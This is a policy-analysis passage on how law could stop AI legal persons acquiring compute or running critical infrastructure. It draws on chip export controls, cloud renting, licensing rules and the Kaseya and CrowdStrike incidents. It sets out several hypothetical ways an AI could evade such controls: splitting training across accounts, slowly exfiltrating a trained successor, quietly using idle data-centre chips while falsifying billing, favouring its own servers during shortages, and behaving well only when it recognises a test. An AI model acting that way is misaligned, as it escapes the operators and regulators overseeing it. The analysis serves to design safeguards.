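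Banks do seem to behave this way. A 2017 survey by Eckert and colleagues found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers. Worldwide, the number of banks that handle payments for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the volume of payments grew. Money-laundering rules and low profits also contributed, so neither figure isolates the effect of sanctions.

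The sanctions on Tornado Cash disrupted lawful activity. GitHub, a website for sharing code, removed the project's code within days of the listing, though OFAC later explained that publishing and discussing the code was legal. Lawful users had to ask OFAC for a licence to withdraw their money from the pools. Someone sent celebrities small, unsolicited sums through Tornado Cash, and some cryptocurrency services then blocked the recipients. An AI legal person could cause the same trouble for a rival by buying enough of its shares to make it a barred company.

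### Barring dealings only in listed assets

Blocking AI legal persons completely would defeat the purpose of giving them property, because they could not trade with anyone. Sanctions can be narrower. Since 2014 the United States has kept a separate list of Russian companies with which Americans are barred from only a few kinds of business. American lenders could not lend Rosneft money for more than 90 days, a limit later cut to 60, and American companies could not help it drill for oil in the Arctic. They could still buy its oil, and BP kept nearly a fifth of its shares. The 50 percent rule also applies to this list, according to the sanctions compliance association ACSS.

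An asset-class ban could work the same way. It would forbid anyone to sell, rent or lend listed chips, weapons or infrastructure to an AI legal person, but would not restrict other trade. Because the ban would cover renting, an AI legal person could not avoid it by using a cloud company. A general licence could let it rent or own enough compute to keep running. The licence could use the chip thresholds that export law already defines.

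Such a ban would probably leave AI legal persons able to trade, but much depends on who is liable. A furniture shop would run no risk by selling to an AI legal person, but a bank might run one by handling its payments, because the bank can't see what each payment buys. The bank might close the account rather than investigate. If AI legal persons lost their bank accounts, a ban on a few assets would shut them out of nearly all trade.

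The law could avoid this by making only suppliers of the listed assets strictly liable, and banks liable only if they knew what a payment was for. Those suppliers already check customers under export law. They would still refuse some lawful human buyers they suspected of fronting for an AI, so the law would need a quick way for such buyers to prove who they are.

Full blocking could be the penalty for breaking the ban. It should deter a rich AI legal person more than a fine, because a forbidden purchase would put its whole business at risk. But blocking would also remove the AI's reasons to keep the peace, so officials would need a way to lift the penalty if the AI surrendered the chips.

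## What chip export controls show about renting compute instead of owning it

A ban on renting compute to AI legal persons burdens suppliers more than a ban on selling it, so it matters whether a ban on sales alone would be enough. American export controls on China have come close to testing this. From October 2022, Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the most powerful American AI chips, and for most of the time since, American policy has been to refuse one. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips in other countries.

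This gap existed because export law regulates shipments. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) says that the 2022 rules applied only to items exported to China and other highly controlled countries. A company in Beijing that uses a chip in Malaysia remotely never receives the chip. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* quotes Nvidia as saying that the rules allow cloud companies to operate outside controlled countries "by design".

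### How Chinese companies used the gap

Some companies turned to renting within months. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company on an American trade blacklist since 2019, rented Nvidia A100s. According to ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*, iFlytek employees told the *Financial Times*, "iFlytek cannot buy chips, but that's not a problem". They described renting as expensive but workable.

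Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* relays a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's best chips there from Oracle. Osawa and Holmes found in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers at data centres outside China.

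The contracts later became very large. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report on Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. One of its deals gives the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. A training run using 40% of those chips' top speed could reach 10^26 operations in just over six months. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above that size to the government.

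The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. The institute expected that, without new rules, rented computing power would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase would account for more than two-fifths of the growth in China's AI computing power.

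Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, enough to power about a million H100s. Many chips therefore reached China despite the ban on buying them. The ban also pushed buyers into renting, which was legal and didn't carry the risk of prison that smugglers face.

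It is hard to say how much of the renting the controls caused. Chinese companies would have rented some chips anyway, as American ones do, and no comparable group of companies was free of controls over the same period. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists several drawbacks of renting abroad: limited allocations, delays on cross-border connections, little freedom to customise the machines, and sometimes queues. Companies that could buy the same chips at home would have had much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

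### Early attempts to regulate renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records of how those customers paid and where they logged in from, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreigner who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025.

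The proposal would have produced records but not forbidden any rentals. It also covered only foreigners, so an AI-run company registered in Delaware would have had to prove little beyond being American.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted renting indirectly. It capped the chips that most countries could import at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless a data-centre operator got special authorisation. Chinese companies would have had fewer chips to rent in Malaysia if it had imported fewer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule.

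Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to a chip over a network much as it regulates the chip's export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. That month the government also reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes the two developments for sending mixed signals. The act was still pending in early December.

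For years, officials did not clearly understand what they were trying to regulate. In August 2026, nearly four years after the ban on buying began, the bureau's enforcement arm was compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies used American chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department finally restricted renting compute on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

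The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a licence to ship listed chips if the shipper knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That threshold is equal to about 760 H100s, and Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia provide at least 20 times as much.

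Morrison Foerster adds that the rule covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This gives the United States power over foreign data centre operators, because most of them will want to buy the next generation of chips. The same threat could help enforce a ban on renting compute to AI legal persons.

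Some of the exceptions would be awkward to copy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. An AI legal person could claim to be using rented chips to choose adverts while using them to train a successor, so someone would have to check how the chips were used.

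The rule is too new to judge, but companies changed their behaviour before it took effect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hurried to rent chips abroad because they feared a crackdown. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). That limit is loose, since it would let a partner rent almost half its chips to Chinese customers.

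After the rule came out, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). An Emirati company that had supplied computing power to Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Both companies went further than the rule required, much as banks often refuse lawful customers to avoid breaking sanctions.

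### What Moonshot expects to lose

The Chinese AI lab Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese lab, may have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

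If Moonshot is right, a ban on buying chips had still allowed renting, which roughly doubled the company's pace. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether renting matters, but it is a forecast from anonymous sources, and a company that opposes a rule has reason to exaggerate the damage. Z.AI is also delayed partly because American labs have become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

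Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes it harder to tell how much compute a lab needs. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little compute. Yu also reports allegations that Moonshot improperly copied capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. An AI legal person could try distillation too, and a ban on compute would not forbid it from paying for another model's answers.

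Moonshot has also looked for other providers to rent from. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a report that the company mostly wanted chips for running its models but also asked about clusters for training. The November rule applies in Europe too, so renting there would help only if the data centre stayed under the limit or got a licence.

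### Training a leading model on a partner's chips

Some of the most successful American labs have also trained their models on other companies' chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic trained its Claude models on Amazon's and Google's. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it owns, but OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without owning the chips.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on these deals, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion in investment. The cloud companies received equity or a share of future revenue, and the labs agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services, so the labs were largely trading stakes in themselves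 for computing time.

According to the report, the cloud companies got not only money but also rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, limits on working with competitors, and access to the labs' models and confidential business information. The labs got discounted computing power, but the report raises the concern that they would find it hard to switch to another provider. A lab in this position has less freedom than one that owns its chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier.

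An AI legal person could make a similar deal by offering its work instead of shares. For example, it could design a training method that a human-owned company uses to train a more capable model on the company's own chips. The AI system would never buy, rent or possess a chip. The company would own the new model, but if that model had the same goals as the AI system, the deal might still advance those goals.

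A ban on use might apply if the AI system directed the training for its own benefit. It would be much harder to apply if the company's managers chose to train the model and paid the system as a contractor, and they would have good reason to, since a better model would be worth a lot to them. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to restrict how human companies use AI in their own research, which goes far beyond limiting what AI systems may own.

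Partnering does leave a human company able to refuse. The Federal Trade Commission's report suggests that the party with the chips can demand a lot of information and influence in return. A careful company could test the new model before using it and insist that its own staff understand the training method, but a ban on ownership would not make a careless company do either.

### What a large training run costs to rent

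An AI legal person that preferred to work alone would need less money than one might expect. At 40% utilisation, a realistic rate for a large training run, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, 25 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, down from $7.72 at the end of October, according to The Business Times. A B300 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit work as the older H100, so an H100 at the same price per operation would cost about $3.16 an hour. The table compares this with buying H100s at $40,000 each and spending $0.75 an hour (a rough guess) on power, space and staff.

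| | Rent | Buy |
|---|---|---|
| **One run of 10^26 operations in 100 days** | $222 million | $1.2 billion |
| **One H100 in constant use for four years** | $111,000 | $66,000 |

A buyer could use or resell the chips after the training run, but buying pays off only after almost two years of constant use. An AI legal person that wanted to train one successor would probably rent even if the law let it buy, so a ban on buying would hardly affect it.

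The ban would be a greater burden on a system that trained models all the time. Over four years, renting would give it about 40% less computing power than buying on the same budget. That would slow the system down but not stop it, and the real difference may be smaller because rental prices usually fall as chips age.

The hourly price may also be too low for a job of this size. An owner of 29,000 connected chips would probably want a long contract. A full year at the same rate would cost about $810 million, though that would leave time for two more runs. Few AI legal persons could afford this at first, but a ban on buying chips would not stop any that could.

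### What a landlord can do that a seller cannot

A company that sells a chip usually loses track of it, but one that rents chips out can record how many each customer uses and for how long, limit the number, and switch them off. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep such records for regulators and help them verify and enforce the rules. A provider can notice a large training run without reading the customer's data, because thousands of chips working together for weeks produce a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic.

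A compute provider can also make it harder for an AI renter to take away a model it has trained. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, so copying it out over a connection limited to one megabit a second would take about 65 days. The same connection could still carry about 125,000 characters of text every second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 to make its own models harder to steal. A provider that did the same for AI renters would remove much of the danger of a renter training a successor and leaving with it, though the renter might compress the model or send it out slowly in pieces.

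A ban on buying compute would therefore push AI legal persons toward supervision only if they had to rent from providers that used these powers.

A company that rents out compute can cut off a customer, but it may act late, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which learned of this from the journalists, investigated and disabled some of the unit's services in September. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

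Privacy protections make it harder to monitor how customers use rented compute. Cloud providers promise not to look at their customers' data, and some newer chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the provider can't read it. Most customers have good reasons to want this. An AI legal person could reasonably be required to give up some of that privacy in order to rent compute, but the provider would first have to know that its customer was an AI.

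### Customer checks and usage limits

A 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposes know-your-customer checks for anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power. Providers would also keep records and report risky cases to the government. Small customers would face no extra paperwork. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something similar just to find out how Chinese companies use rented chips.

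The threshold for AI legal persons would have to be much lower than the November rule's limit for Chinese companies. A tenant with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training within months. Limiting total use over time would be better. An allowance of 1 million H100-hours a year would let an AI legal person run about 114 chips around the clock, and repeating V3's training would use up nearly three years' allowance.

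Small providers are a weak point because they have fewer compliance staff and may need the money more, but one with a few hundred chips can't host a large run, which needs 29,000 H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, so a large run would use only 0.3% of the rental supply.

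A tenant could also split its work among accounts. Reaching 29,000 H100s would take 39 accounts with about 750 each. Ordinary training would work badly over the slow links between accounts. Splitting is more practical for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from its successes, because separate machines can generate most of the attempts and send only the results to a central site.

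Providers can't detect such splitting by themselves, because each sees only its own customers. A regulator would need a register of everyone who rents large amounts of compute, including human customers, and companies would object to giving competitors or governments a record of their research plans.

Intermediaries would make the register less reliable. The *New York Times* has reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. A data centre's owner may check its tenant carefully and still not know who uses the machines. An AI legal person could hire a similar company, so the duty to check would have to extend to resellers and contractors. The 2024 proposal extended a similar duty to foreign resellers.

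Foreign hosts would be the hardest to regulate. The United States can threaten to withhold future chips from a landlord in Malaysia, but that threat won't work on one that uses Chinese chips or no longer needs new American ones. Stan reports that Commerce may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions. A country that earned a lot from AI tenants might accept the penalties. The landlords would also have reason to resist, judging by Nscale's Chinese leases, which are worth $3 billion.

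### How Chinese companies differ from AI legal persons

A compute ban might work better on AI legal persons than export controls have on Chinese companies. China has its own chip industry and a government that can bargain with Washington, and an AI legal person would normally have neither. A Chinese lab that loses its chips in Malaysia still has its staff and offices, but an AI system that loses all its compute stops running, so a compute provider discovering a breach is a much greater threat to it. The United States has also tried to slow China while profiting from chip sales, and a government with a clearer aim might enforce a ban more consistently.

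In other respects, the AI system has the advantage. A compute provider can look up a company's headquarters and parent company, while an AI system could open accounts through many companies in many countries at once. It could also have copies of itself negotiate with every provider and accept the first offer made without careful checks.

A ban on AI legal persons acquiring compute would also have to meet a stricter standard than export controls do. Export controls can achieve their purpose by making a whole country's AI industry slower or more expensive, even if many chips get through. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats self-improving AI as central to the current debate over these controls. In a race between countries, a delay of six months could matter a great deal. But a single lease could defeat a ban meant to stop an AI legal person from training a dangerous successor.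 The Chinese record is therefore good evidence that buyers will rent when the law allows it, but much weaker evidence that a ban on both buying and renting would be effective enough.

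## Running critical infrastructure as a contractor without owning it

An AI legal person that can't buy chips or a power station may still be able to rent the chips or run the station under contract. Human companies do this routinely. Georgia Power owns the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia with three others, but a separate company, Southern Nuclear, operates it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Operating License NPF-81*, for one of the plant's reactors, records that the owners gave Southern Nuclear "exclusive responsibility and control" over operation and maintenance. According to Southern Company's *Southern Nuclear to Operate Georgia Nuclear Power Plants*, Southern Nuclear and Georgia Power have the same parent company. An AI contractor might have no such tie to the owners.

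A ban on owning critical infrastructure would not affect a contract to run it. Some existing laws cover operators, either by applying to whoever controls a company in practice or by requiring a license for the work.

### Tests of who is really in charge

In its 1963 decision *Intermountain Microwave*, the FCC set out six questions for deciding who controls a licence holder: whether the holder has unrestricted use of its own equipment, and who runs daily operations, sets policy, hires and fires, pays the bills and receives the profits.

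Under the six questions, a company's majority owner may not be the one who controls it. La Star applied for a mobile-phone licence in Louisiana that was open only to firms controlled by a local telephone company. An eligible firm owned 51% of La Star, but the FCC dismissed the application because it thought that firm was not in control. The D.C. Circuit threw out the decision in *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994). The FCC had used some of the six questions and skipped others without explaining why. It had also counted the minority owner's help with the application against La Star, although in a similar case it had accepted a licence holder that only reviewed, signed and forwarded filings that others wrote.

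By that standard, a human manager who signs whatever an AI system drafts could count as in control. The FCC also distinguishes influence from control. Control requires the power to "determine" a company's policies or "dominate" its affairs, so even a very influential AI contractor might not meet the test.

The FCC stopped using the six questions for leases of radio frequencies in 2003 because they hindered leasing. Under the FCC's *De facto control standard for spectrum leasing arrangements* (2016), a licence holder keeps control if it acts as a "spectrum manager" that oversees the tenant and is responsible for the tenant's compliance, even if the tenant runs the network day to day. Utilities that wanted to hire AI operators would push for a control test to be loosened in a similar way.

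### Licences for the job itself

Much of this argument does not arise in nuclear law, because using a reactor requires a license, as does owning one. Southern Nuclear needed the regulator's approval to run the Vogtle plant, even though it was not buying any of it.

The people at a reactor's controls need their own licences too, and an AI legal person could not get one under the current rules. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* defines an operator as an "individual" and requires a medical examination, a written exam and an operating test. Applicants must also have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on a simulator. According to eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, the holder can't transfer the licence, which covers only the controls it names at one facility.

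But the rules define controls as equipment that "directly affects" the reactor's power level, and a grid operator that asks a plant for more or less power doesn't operate that equipment. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that a new, optional set of reactor rules took effect in April 2026. Among these rules, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows a reactor to follow a grid operator's requests if a licensed operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe one. On this wording, an AI system that dispatches power could raise and lower a reactor's output without a licence, and no human would have to approve each change.

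The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires certified people to fill the posts that control the grid in real time. Uncertified staff may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same post, who remains ultimately responsible.

The organisations that run the grid also need certification. MRO is one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, and its *Organization Certification* lists replacing a control room's main software among the most common reasons for a new review. A company that takes over a certified operator's duties by contract may have to pass a readiness evaluation, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Annual Reminder to RF Entities 2025* (2024).

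Suppliers of equipment and software are harder to regulate. Other NERC standards require utilities to assess the risks from their suppliers and to be able to cut off a supplier's remote access. These duties fall on the utilities because the federal energy regulator cannot impose them on suppliers directly. An AI legal person that sold dispatch software could therefore have a lot of influence over the grid without having any direct duties under the standards.

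### Contractors that run other organisations' computers

A *managed service provider* is a contractor that runs another organisation's computer systems. The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers medium-sized and large providers whether they work on the customer's premises or remotely. They must manage security risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not finished doing so, and in January 2026 it proposed amendments to simplify the rules.

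Britain is further behind. Shelby's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) calls the bill, introduced in November 2025, the country's biggest reform of cybersecurity law in nearly a decade. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December 2026, so it was not yet law at the start of that month. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that most of the new duties will also need further regulations before they apply.

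The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover medium-sized and large managed service providers and let regulators designate other suppliers as critical. It would also cover data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if they serve only their owner, according to a document published by the UK Parliament. The bill is partly a response to attacks through contractors. In May 2024, hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through a managed service provider, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. A month later, an attack on a supplier of blood tests and other pathology services to the National Health Service led to the postponement of more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

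Both laws regulate contractors for what they do, regardless of who owns the systems. But they mainly require good security and prompt reporting, and an AI legal person could do both. They are designed for contractors that make mistakes or are attacked by outsiders, whereas part of the worry about an AI contractor is that it might misuse its own access.

Late amendments to the British bill come closer to a ban. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, possibly by stopping essential services from buying from them. Restricting the buyers would be a sensible way to bar AI operators too. Regulators already know who the utilities are, so forbidding them to hire AI legal persons is easier than finding every AI legal person that offers its services.

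### Kaseya and CrowdStrike

The American company Kaseya sells software that managed service providers use to control their customers' computers. On 2 July 2021 a criminal group exploited a flaw in the software to send out ransomware disguised as a routine update. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. Kaseya had told customers to exempt some of its folders from antivirus checks, which made the attack easier.

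Kaseya estimated that the attackers broke into fewer than 60 of its more than 35,000 direct customers. Through them, the ransomware reached as many as 1,500 other businesses. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, was not a Kaseya customer, but the company that looked after its tills used Kaseya's software. The tills stopped working, and Coop had to close most of its roughly 800 shops. The attackers demanded $70 million to unlock everyone's files.

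Kaseya owned nothing in Coop's shops, and Coop had no contract with it that a regulator could have examined. Once the attackers had the provider's access, they needed no further permission. An AI legal person working as a contractor would have similar access from its first day. A rule can also easily miss the important company. A law that covered only managed service providers would have applied to the firms that used Kaseya's software, but not necessarily to Kaseya.

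CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, caused much wider disruption by accident. Its software runs in the core of the Windows operating system to stop attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made the software try to read 21 pieces of data when only 20 were available. Computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff often had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion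 in total. That is well above CrowdStrike's annual revenue of about $3 billion, so here too damages could not have covered the harm.

Many organisations with nothing else in common failed within the same hour because they all relied on CrowdStrike. AI operators could make this kind of failure worse. If copies of one model ran the control rooms of 20 utilities, a mistake in the model or a deliberate decision could affect all 20 at once. Most of CrowdStrike's customers were working again within days because they still had staff who knew how to run and repair their systems, but a utility that had let an AI system run its control room for ten years might no longer have such staff.

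### Where AI systems already work

In most control rooms, AI systems still only advise. CAISO, which operates California's grid and monitors reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take power stations or lines out of service. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system with CAISO and sells it.

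That decision may become less meaningful as the system improves. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each. If reviewers spent that long checking the agents' work, the agents would save no time, so any savings depend on reviewers trusting at least some of the recommendations.

Other tools help operators deal with alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute says it has one that answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks the most urgent (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a similar national laboratory tool that runs on the utility's own computers. Water companies use AI mainly to find leaks and predict equipment failures, and their staff decide how to respond.

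Some systems act without a person approving each step. Since 2018 an AI system has directly controlled the cooling in some of Google's data centres. It sends new settings every five minutes, the local control system checks them against safety limits, and staff can take back control at any time. An earlier version only made recommendations, but staff found carrying them out too much work. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, uses software to schedule the charging of hundreds of thousands of electric cars. Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud introduced an agent in 2025 that detects problems in mobile networks and can correct some of them itself.

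Regulators are more cautious about systems that could hurt people. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advised against letting large language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

### An AI legal person hired to dispatch power

Suppose a utility with 20 power stations hires an AI legal person to decide how much power each station produces from minute to minute. The utility still owns everything and pays the AI a fixed fee. The AI could cause a blackout by sending the wrong instructions. It could also do damage that is harder to notice, such as keeping power on at the data centre that hosts its own chips when a shortage forces the utility to cut someone off.

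| What the AI legal person does | Ownership ban | Control test | Role licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buys a power station and hires people to run it** | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| **Manages the whole utility under a contract** | Allows | Forbids | Forbids only the licensed jobs |
| **Sends instructions to the power stations** | Allows | Probably allows | Forbids without a licence |
| **Advises a licensed person who sends them** | Allows | Allows | Usually allows |

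The ownership ban doesn't apply here, because the AI buys nothing. The control test adds little. Of the FCC's six questions, only the one about daily operations suggests that the AI is in control, and only in part, because the utility still runs its repair crews and billing. The other five indicate that the utility is in control, since it sets policy, hires the staff, pays the bills, takes the profits and can use its equipment as it likes.

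A role licence applies directly to sending instructions. Under NERC's standard, the AI could not hold a certified operator's post. But the standard's exception for supervised work refers to "personnel", and a utility could argue that the AI is only the certified operator's tool. Grids already rely on automatic systems that adjust power stations every few seconds without anyone approving each change.

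Requiring a person to approve every instruction would add little oversight. If the AI gave each of the 20 stations a new target every five minutes, the operator would have to check 5,760 instructions a day, or one every 15 seconds.

Fixed limits would work better. The licence could forbid the AI to move total output more than 100 megawatts from the forecast in any five minutes without a person's approval. Creating a gap of 1,000 megawatts would then take 50 minutes, which gives the control room time to notice and take over. A separate system that can block instructions would have to enforce the limit, as in the new reactor rules. The grid needs a much faster response when a large power station fails suddenly, but the utility could leave that to its existing automatic reserves and human operators.

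### Running a data centre for someone else

An AI legal person could also get around a ban on acquiring compute by working as a contractor. It might take a job assigning customers' work to the chips in a data centre, without owning or renting any of them. If the data centre had 29,000 H100s and a tenth were idle at any time, the AI could quietly use about 2,900, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 40 days.

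The owner could detect this fairly easily by comparing the electricity bill with customers' invoices, because busy chips use much more power than idle ones. But an AI that also managed the billing might be able to falsify the comparison. A ban on acquiring compute should therefore treat scheduling work in a large data centre as a restricted role, or at least require someone else to keep the meter readings.

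### Barring AI operators or licensing them

The main objection to barring AI legal persons from operating infrastructure is the loss of large benefits. The UK government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* estimates that a smart and flexible energy system could save up to £10 billion a year by 2050, by reducing the need for new power stations and lines. Such a system has to adjust millions of car chargers, heaters and batteries, which people can't do by hand. But the estimate is not specific to AI, and a human-owned company could get much of the benefit by using AI as a tool. The loss from a ban would be the extra benefit of letting the AI itself be the contractor, which nobody seems to have estimated.

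Britain plans to regulate companies that control these devices, regardless of who owns them. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) describes a planned licence for "load controllers". A company will need the licence if it creates the signal that tells an appliance when to use power, or changes the signal's effect on the appliance. Doing this without a licence or an exemption will be an offence.

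The cybersecurity bill would add duties for the largest load controllers. According to the UK government's *Large load controllers*, it would cover any company able to control 300 megawatts or more, and intermediaries with authority to alter load control signals. A home car charger uses about 7 kilowatts, so about 43,000 chargers would reach the threshold.

A single company of that size probably could not cause a blackout on an ordinary day. In August 2019 Britain suddenly lost about 1,900 megawatts of generation, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. It would take six or seven companies at the threshold to have a similar effect, but copies of the same model might run all of them. A licence for AI operators should therefore limit both the load each company controls and the total load that copies of one model control.

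The proposed exemptions could also leave out operators with a dangerous amount of control. One would exempt companies that control appliances only to benefit consumers and provide no service to grid operators or electricity traders. An AI system that charged a million cars when electricity was cheapest could qualify, even though switching on every charger at once would add about 7,000 megawatts of demand. The exemption suits the programme's aims of protecting consumers and supporting a flexible grid, but a rule about AI operators could not include it.

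A licence also can't establish what an AI operator is trying to achieve. A simulator test shows that the AI can do the job, but an AI that recognised the simulator could behave well only during the test. Retraining the AI should trigger a new review, as new control software already does for grid operators.

Licensing still seems better than a complete bar for most functions, provided that the licence limits what the AI can do rather than relying on its good intentions. A complete bar makes more sense for the few jobs where one wrong instruction could do irreversible harm, such as working the controls of a conventional reactor. For the rest, the utility should have to keep enough certified staff to run the system without the AI, and those staff should practise doing so. This would use up some of the savings, but without those staff the utility could not safely cancel the contract.

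## Trials of AI agents that buy things, and how a seller could recognise one

A ban on buying compute matters only if AI systems can find suppliers, agree terms and pay. Since 2025, several trials have given AI agents money and a business to run. None of the agents was a legal person, so a company had to own everything for them.

### Anthropic's office shop

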